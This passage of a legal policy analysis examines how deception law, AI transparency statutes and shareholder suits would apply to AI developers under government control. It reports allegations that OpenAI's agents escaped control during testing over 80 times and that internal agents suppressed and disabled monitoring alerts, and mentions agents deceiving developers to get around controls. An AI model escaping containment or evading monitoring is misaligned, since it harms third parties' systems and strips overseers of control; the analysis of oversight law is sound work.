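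Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI may have found some of the others after it published the lower figure, so the gap doesn't prove deception. The omission would be much easier to call misleading if OpenAI already knew of them and let people think that 27 was the total.

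The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't require a promise, so a developer that made no safety pledges could face it too. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. California argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

The state wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, Xinhua reported. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

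In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company took the incidents seriously and would keep working with the state. The first point could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does little to rebut the deception claim, which is about whether OpenAI's conduct matched its statements.

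All of these claims are still allegations. Reuters reported on the case again a week after it was filed, in The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, and mentioned no ruling.

### Florida and the nonprofits

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Its case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children and people in crisis, so it fits deception law better than California's does. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and points to advertising that told parents the product was safe for teenagers. A parent could plainly rely on such a claim when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in question to seek real-world support, according to WZID's *Florida sues OpenAI and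 CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*.

Four of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI allege deceptive or unfair practices, and the others cover negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The state expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

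On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* draws heavily on the developers' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems but keep building them. That argument still applies if a developer withdraws its safety promises.

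The nonprofits are asking only for an injunction. Private parties can't collect civil penalties under this law, and since 2004 they have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can sometimes meet that requirement with the staff time it spent responding to the practice.

A coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. A private developer therefore can't rely on one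 friendly official or party to keep it out of court.

### Whether the FTC could act against a federal developer

The FTC can act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". A private developer is still a corporation if it takes federal orders, sells the government some of its shares, or is in conservatorship. An office in a government department is neither a corporation nor a partnership, and probably not a person. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to challenge patents under a 2011 statute, because courts presume that Congress doesn't mean the government when it uses that word. A federal appeals court had held in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990) that a state acting as a sovereign isn't a "person" under the FTC Act.

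A government corporation is a closer case. The FTC Act defines a corporation as a body organized to do business for its own profit or that of its members. A federal corporation could sell millions of AI subscriptions and still argue that Congress created it to serve the public. It could also cite *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" under antitrust law. Congress has since written a limited exception to that rule for the Postal Service, but it wouldn't cover a new AI corporation.

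Even if the commission had jurisdiction, it would still have to choose to use it. The FTC Act allows the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. President Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of those grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court allowed the dismissal to stand in September 2025 while it considered whether such limits are constitutional.

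Without the limit, the president could immediately fire commissioners who voted to sue the government's own AI unit. Their case might not reach court anyway. Under a 1979 executive order, agencies whose heads the president can fire at will must normally take legal disputes with one another to the Attorney General, whom the president can also fire at will, before going to court.

Commissioners with secure jobs would be freer to act, but they would still face limits. In February 2025, Trump ordered executive-branch employees, including those at independent commissions, not to advance legal positions that contradict the president's or the Attorney General's. If either declared that a federal AI corporation fell outside the FTC Act, the order would bar FTC lawyers from arguing otherwise.

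Federal courts also hear only genuine disputes between opposing parties, and a dispute between two bodies that answer to the president may not qualify. But in 2002 a federal appeals court agreed to hear a case between the TVA and the Environmental Protection Agency over an air-pollution order, partly because the TVA controls its own litigation. An AI corporation with its own lawyers might be open to suit for the same reason, but an office inside the Pentagon would not.

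The FTC Act applies in full to a private company under government direction, but the FTC's incentives to enforce it are uncertain. The FTC's chairman already helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. That role could make the commission quicker to punish a developer that hides incidents, but it could also make the commission slower to punish one that cut corners to meet a deadline set by the task force or its government partners.

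### The California case under each form of control

The table gives the outcome for the FTC and for California if the government had taken control of OpenAI before the July attack and everything else had happened as California alleges. In this scenario, Congress copied the housing statute for the conservatorship and gave no special consent to state regulation.

| Legal form | FTC action | California's deception suit | California's power to demand documents |
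|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction or with a minority state shareholding | Weakens, because the FTC has less reason to act | Holds, unless the government required the practice | Holds, except for classified work |
| Conservatorship | Weakens | Weakens: restitution may survive, but penalties and court orders probably don't | Weakens |
| Government corporation | Lapses in practice | Lapses | Lapses |
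| Agency unit | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

If OpenAI stayed private but under federal direction, it would still be the defendant. It could probably move the suit to federal court if it ran the test for a federal official, but the federal judge would still apply California's law. OpenAI might argue that the government required the practice. Florida's statute includes a version of this defense, exempting acts that federal law requires or specifically permits. A federal contract to measure hacking skills wouldn't qualify. A lawful order to run the test without a sandbox might, but it wouldn't account for OpenAI's public claim that its sandboxes were secure.

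Secrecy could damage California's case more than any legal defense. If the test was classified, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep the logs out of court. California might then be able to quote the promise but not prove what happened.

A state attorney general would lose more from a conservatorship than an injured firm would, because California's suit asks mainly for penalties and court orders, not damages. Restitution would still be available, but most people injured by a runaway agent have never paid OpenAI any money that it could return.

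With a government corporation, the main obstacle is intergovernmental immunity, which a sue-and-be-sued clause doesn't remove.

The nuisance claim might do slightly better, as North Carolina's suit against the TVA suggests. The state sued in 2006, arguing that pollution from the TVA's coal plants was a public nuisance. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, relying in part on the Clean Air Act, which requires federal facilities to comply with state pollution requirements. A trial judge then ordered cleaner equipment at four plants, but the appeals court reversed the order in 2010, holding that nuisance law couldn't displace the detailed system of emissions permits. So a state can sometimes bring a nuisance suit against a federal corporation, but North Carolina had a statute to rely on, and California has no comparable one for AI.

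A state has no deception claim against an agency unit and no defendant to sue. In a complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General described the Unfair Competition Law as a power to enjoin "any person" who engages in unfair competition. But California courts don't count public bodies as persons under that law, and in *Trinkle v. California State Lottery* (1999) an appeals court refused to apply it even to the state's own lottery. Even if the law did apply, federal immunity would defeat the suit. Florida's strategy of suing the chief executive personally would also fail, since federal officials are generally immune from state penalties for doing their jobs.

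The nonprofits would have to replace their claims under California law. They could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a federal court to review an agency's actions and sometimes to order it to act. But the court can order only action that the law requires, and a pledge seldom creates such a duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups said a federal land agency had failed to monitor off-road vehicles in certain areas, as its management plan had said it would. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts ordinarily could not enforce such a statement.

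A published promise to monitor is harder to enforce in court when an agency makes it. California can argue that OpenAI deceived people by promising monitoring and not doing it. Courts would normally treat the same promise in an agency's plan as a statement of intentions that depend on budgets and priorities. A law passed in 2000 lets people ask agencies to correct inaccurate information, but in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) a federal appeals court held that the law gives them no right to sue if the agency refuses.

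European consumer-protection law, by contrast, can cover public bodies. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German public health insurer that had told its members they might lose money if they switched to another fund. The insurer argued that the rules didn't apply to a public body with a public mission. The court disagreed and treated it as a trader. A European government that took over a developer would therefore not automatically escape deception law for what it told its customers.

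### What the penalties would come to

The size of California's penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe at most 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it counted only the 53 incidents that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, the maximum would be $265,000. Either amount would be negligible for OpenAI, which Florida values at more than $850 billion in its complaint.

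A deception case is about statements, so a court may count violations by how often the company made the statements or how many people received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each marketing communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum. The appeals court upheld more than 240,000 violations.

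Suppose a court found 100,000 violations by each OpenAI defendant, perhaps because that many Californians had received a misleading assurance. At the full rate, the penalty would be 100,000 × 2 × $2,500, or $500 million. That is still less than 0.1% of the company's reported value. The court order could cost OpenAI more, because it could stop or slow the tests that new models depend on.

California would recover none of the $500 million from a federal agency. Even where Congress has made federal facilities obey state rules, states may not be able to collect fines. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to let Ohio fine the federal government for past pollution at a uranium plant because Congress hadn't clearly agreed to such fines.

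The people whose computers the agents damaged could still claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act. If each of the 80 incidents had caused $100,000 of property damage, and every owner filed on time and proved negligence, the government would pay $8 million. California would receive a share only if it owned some of the damaged property. The payments would hurt the AI unit less than they would hurt a company, because awards above $2,500 generally come from a central Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget.

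### Suits already filed and conduct before a takeover

OpenAI would remain liable for misleading statements made before a takeover, as it would for injury claims. California has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so it could sue as late as July 2030 over statements made in July 2026. Pending suits don't end just because the defendant has sold its business.

If the government bought the models and hired the staff, a court order requiring OpenAI to run its tests safely would achieve nothing, because OpenAI would no longer run any and the order wouldn't bind the agency that had taken over the work. In such a suit, the state could still seek penalties for past violations, as long as the company had money to pay them.

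In a conservatorship or a purchase of shares, the company keeps its business and its lawsuits. But a conservatorship statute could pause pending cases, and Congress could end them, as it did for telephone companies that helped the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance. After the press revealed that help in 2005, customers sued and several states opened investigations. In 2008 Congress created a procedure for dismissing the suits, including those already in court, and barred states from investigating or penalizing the companies over their assistance. A federal appeals court upheld the companies' immunity in 2011.

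Those companies were private throughout, so a developer could lose its exposure to state enforcement without any change in ownership if Congress decided that its government work mattered more. The transitional clauses of a takeover statute deserve as much attention as the section that creates the new body.

### How much an unproven lever is worth

A skeptic could object that the takeover would remove very little, because consumer-protection law may not work against private developers either. No court has yet decided whether a company's promise about how it tests AI models can deceive consumers, and California might lose such a case.

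The objection is strongest against the nuisance claims. California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly, holding paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law wasn't meant to regulate products. Neither case involved software that broke into strangers' computers during a test.

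The deception claims have stronger legal support. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident sued Nike over public statements it had made, in press releases, letters and elsewhere, about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, but the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech to which the state's false-advertising and unfair-competition laws could apply. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. Nike's statements closely resemble a safety framework, which is also a company's public account of conduct its customers can't see.

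An investigation can also produce useful information before any court rules. The figure of more than 80 incidents became public because OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, which put it in a complaint. This was a modest success, since the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and refusing to describe every incident. A judge can compel a private company to comply with a subpoena, but state courts generally can't enforce one against a federal agency.

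The loss would therefore be real, but smaller than the $500 million example implies. I put more weight on the investigations than on the penalties.

Deception law punishes broken promises, so it perversely gives a private developer a reason to promise less, or to replace "we will" with "we aim to". A government takeover would remove that reason, because nobody could sue the agency over its statements. The agency could then publish a stricter pledge than any company has signed, but outsiders could infer very little from its strictness about how the agency ran its tests.

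## Testing the laws that make developers publish and follow safety frameworks

Deception law doesn't require a company to promise anything, but since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. A regulator enforcing these laws doesn't have to show that a broken promise misled a consumer, but it does have to show that the developer fits the law's definitions, which lawmakers wrote mostly with companies in mind.

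### What the laws require

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

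A large developer's framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. (SB 53 also protects employees who report danger.)

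Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, but the term is narrow. The agent that destroyed $2 million of data and equipment at the Ohio logistics firm would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It could still qualify if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed something closer to that description in October, when it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The public won't see the incident reports that developers file, because SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

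New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul had the legislature align it with that law. Davis Polk summarizes the act as requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could use that power to make New York's law stricter over time, while California's attorney general can only enforce SB 53 as written.

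The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. In July 2025, independent experts gave the European Commission a code of practice that providers can choose to follow to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did, write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. The European regulator therefore gets more information than California's does, although the European public may get less than the public in California.

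| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
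| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

Governor Hochul's office announced New York's penalties when she signed the law. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe the European Commission €600 million, hundreds of times the most that either state could charge for a single violation. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

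### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman called the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

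OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the model's safety report, which said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and in-house experts had found no such autonomy. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

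The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework might not protect it in court. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such excuse for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a judge would have to decide what the framework required. The judge could fairly read the gaps against OpenAI because it wrote the document, though OpenAI could reply that a voluntary plan means what the company intended.

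As far as the public record shows, no judge has had to rule on the question. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and that office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a penalty. California sued OpenAI in November, but the investigation behind that suit began after the Hugging Face attack in July, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The reported claims are deception and public nuisance. The state had a practical reason to prefer the older laws. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine, whereas the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change how it runs its tests.

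The episode still shows that SB 53 is useful. Outsiders could argue about the alleged breach using documents that OpenAI had published, without needing a leak or subpoena. If a government developer published neither a framework nor a safety report, a group like the Midas Project would have no documents to compare.

### Whether a government developer fits the definitions

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained" a frontier model, but doesn't say whether a government can be a person. As with the Unfair Competition Law, California's courts usually exclude public bodies from the word "person" if including them would interfere with their sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under the California False Claims Act, but that charter schools run by nonprofit corporations were.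 By that reasoning, SB 53 doesn't cover a unit of a government agency but might cover a separately incorporated government corporation.

A government laboratory with no sales would also struggle to meet the revenue test, because money that Congress appropriates isn't revenue in the ordinary sense. The law adds the revenues of affiliates, including any person who controls the developer, but the federal government, which takes in trillions of dollars a year, is an affiliate only if it is a person. The argument that an agency isn't a person, which keeps it out of the first definition, therefore also excludes the Treasury's income from the revenue test.

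Suppose instead that a government corporation counts as a person, takes over a developer in the middle of 2027 and immediately stops selling its models. Its sales from early 2027 could make it a large developer for all of 2028, but it would drop below the threshold in 2029. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on any model it kept to itself, because that duty begins only when a developer makes the model available to a third party.

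Even without taking over a developer, the federal government could use provisions in SB 53 to make much of the law ineffective by contract. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A Pentagon contract that forbade a developer to publish its test results would therefore override the duty to publish them, but a contract that only set a tight deadline would not. Developers can also redact documents to protect national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as the security concern permits, say what kind of material they removed and why.

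New York also defines a frontier developer as a "person", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, so a federal agency could make the same argument there.

The EU's definition is broader. A "provider" can be a company, a person or a "public authority, agency or other body", whether or not it charges for its model. Its duties begin when it places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. An American government corporation that sold subscriptions in Paris would therefore be a provider, but a Maryland laboratory that served only American agencies would not. The €15 million alternative penalty applies even to a provider with no turnover.

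The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national-security purposes, regardless of who runs them. A state-owned company that sells chatbots therefore can't use the exclusion, though a private arms company can. The Act's preamble says that a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes stays within the rules. It is unclear how the exclusion affects the duties to assess systemic risk, because it refers to AI systems and those duties apply to the underlying models. A government that put one model into both a targeting system and a public chatbot would still have a weak case for exempting the model altogether.

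### When the wording fits and the law still fails

A federal corporation that sold AI in Los Angeles could meet every definition in SB 53 and still ignore the law because of intergovernmental immunity. California can't fix that by redrafting the law. Congress could consent to state regulation, but a developer that was an agency unit could then argue that it isn't a "person" under SB 53. Covering such a unit would probably require both Congress and the California legislature to act.

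The Commission faces neither of these obstacles with an American developer, but it would have difficulty collecting a fine. Even when European courts can hear a claim against a foreign state, they separately protect property that the state uses for public purposes, such as an embassy's bank account. The EU's founding treaty also makes Commission fines directly enforceable only against "persons other than States". A US government corporation with an office and bank accounts in Dublin would have trouble claiming that it is a State. A unit of the Pentagon would argue that it is one, and it would probably own nothing in Europe that a court could seize.

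California would have the same problem with a laboratory inside a Chinese ministry. The Commission has another option if an EU member state takes over a developer. If France nationalized Mistral, the country's leading developer, and refused to make it comply, the Commission could take France to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine member states that disobey its judgments.

The verdicts below apply to a case where the US government takes over an American developer, Congress gives no special consent to state regulation, and the conservatorship follows the housing statute.

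| Legal form | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction | Weakens, because federal contracts and secrecy can displace duties | Holds for models sold in Europe; lapses for purely military systems |
| Private company with a minority state shareholding | Holds | Holds |
| Conservatorship | Weakens: the duties continue, but the state probably can't collect fines | Holds while the company sells in Europe |
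| Government corporation | Lapses because of immunity, even if the corporation is a "person" | Weakens: the duties apply to European sales, but fines are harder to collect |
| Agency unit | Lapses because of both the wording and immunity | Weakens if it sells in Europe; otherwise lapses |

### What a regulator can do by closing its market

A regulator that can't collect a fine may still be able to keep a product out of its market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. If a foreign government refused to comply, European authorities could still put pressure on the local cloud companies, app stores and businesses that supplied its model to users.

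Italy's orders against two foreign AI developers had different results. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored access about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but anyone could still download the model's weights from elsewhere.

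The two companies valued the Italian market differently, and government developers would too. A corporation that Congress expected to support itself through sales would have a strong reason to keep European customers, while an intelligence unit would have almost none. The US government might also respond to a European ban with tariffs. California and New York have even less leverage, because they can decline to buy a federal corporation's products for their own offices but can't stop it from selling to their residents.

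### Federal proposals to override the state laws

Congress could also override the state laws even if every developer stayed private. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. Earlier in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

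The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them keep general fraud and consumer protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June, which would have overridden state laws for three years. They narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

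The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, as the bill's targets. The bill would leave laws of general application in place, so California could still bring a deception case like the one it filed in November. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

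The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard to replace what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). For private developers, that standard would in some ways be tougher than SB 53. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the rules alongside the U.S. attorney general.

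The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do much less about a government developer. Although it covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which sounds broader than "person", it copies SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity. It also treats a developer as large only if, over 36 months, the developer both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenues above $50 million. A government laboratory could spend $10 billion and still fail the revenue test, unless a court counted the government itself as an affiliate.

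The order of events could therefore matter, because if the FRONTIER Act passed before a takeover, the state frameworks would already be gone. Enforcement would fall mainly to the US attorney general and a new under secretary of commerce, both of whom work for the president. State attorneys general who had opted in could try to sue a federal corporation, but they would need clearer consent from Congress than the word "entity" provides.

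## Testing pressure from shareholders, investors and boards

Investors can sue a company without a regulator if a broken pledge costs them money, and can sometimes sue its directors on the company's behalf. A board can also keep a pledge by refusing a customer, and attorneys general can enforce the purposes of a charity that controls a developer. These pressures depend on shares, directors and charitable assets, and a state that takes over a developer can buy the shares, replace the directors or take control of the assets.

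### False statements to investors

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, lets investors recover losses if a company misled them about something material. They must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they traded in reliance on the statement or on a price that reflected it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The rule applies to voluntary promises, and to both private and listed companies.

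Investors would have a good case against a developer that told them it isolates all dangerous tests, knew that its agents kept escaping, and saw its share price fall when the press found out. A company that had said only "safety is our priority" would probably win, because courts treat such phrases as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Forecasts are also hard to challenge in court if they come with proper warnings.

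The nearest precedent is the $200 million Boeing paid in 2022 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. According to the SEC, Boeing assured the public after the first crash that the plane was safe, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 over a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users. After finding the flaw, it had told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A developer could face the same complaint if it warns investors that its models "could" escape when some already have.

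The law is stricter about the documents a company files to sell shares to the public, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Once such a registration takes effect, people who buy the registered shares can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that the company meant to mislead. A safety promise in the filing is therefore easier to enforce than the same promise on Anthropic's website.

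In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the filing promises less than Anthropic's reputation might suggest. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other steps it proposes for "Pacing the Frontier" depend on the rest of the industry joining. As long as rivals stay out, no investor can say Anthropic has broken its word on those steps. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Securities law, like deception law, gives a company a reason to promise less.

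### Boards that ignore warnings

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders who accuse directors of ignoring a danger usually claim a breach of the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 decision in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's most serious risks, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings, but not if they are merely careless.

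In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Directors of an AI company who never asked how it contained its tests would also be vulnerable to a similar suit. The board committees that the White House accord requires would protect directors against the charge that they had no oversight system, but the committees' papers would also record what the directors knew.

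Courts applying *Caremark* have mostly punished boards that tolerated lawbreaking. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's subprime losses, reasoning that judging business risk was the directors' job. A court might also see departing from a purely voluntary pledge as a business risk. California's SB 53 strengthens *Caremark* claims involving large developers, because it made failing to follow a published framework illegal. If Congress overrides SB 53, the state will lose its power to enforce the law, and shareholders will lose some of the advantage it gave them.

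Shareholders are already bringing such suits over AI, though none of the recent ones concerns catastrophic risk. On November 11, 2026, Alphabet investor Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, over the use of pirated datasets and people's voiceprints to train AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). Rosen alleges that the board ignored red flags and brought on a "tidal wave of litigation", as quoted in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026) reports that the complaint also links the risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks, presumably on the theory that Alphabet overpaid for its own stock.

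Apple's leaders face a suit over copyrighted training data (Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). An Oklahoma police pension fund is suing Alphabet's directors over privacy, and its complaint cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general (Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026)).

In each of these cases, shareholders can point to something that has cost the company money or probably will. An escaped agent that did $2 million of damage would barely show in Alphabet's accounts, and a near miss wouldn't show at all. So derivative suits tend to follow enforcement by someone else. In 2025, for example, Meta's directors and officers agreed to a $190 million settlement of a suit that arose partly from the $5 billion privacy fine. If a takeover stops regulators from fining a developer,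 it also removes much of the loss that shareholders could ask directors to repay.

### Public benefit duties and charitable control

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit written into its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

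Delaware law allows only shareholders, not the public, to sue to enforce this duty. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A 2% stake in a private developer worth $500 billion would cost $10 billion, so many more investors could sue if the company went public. They would still probably lose, because directors satisfy the duty with almost any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

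Anthropic has a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. But Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave.

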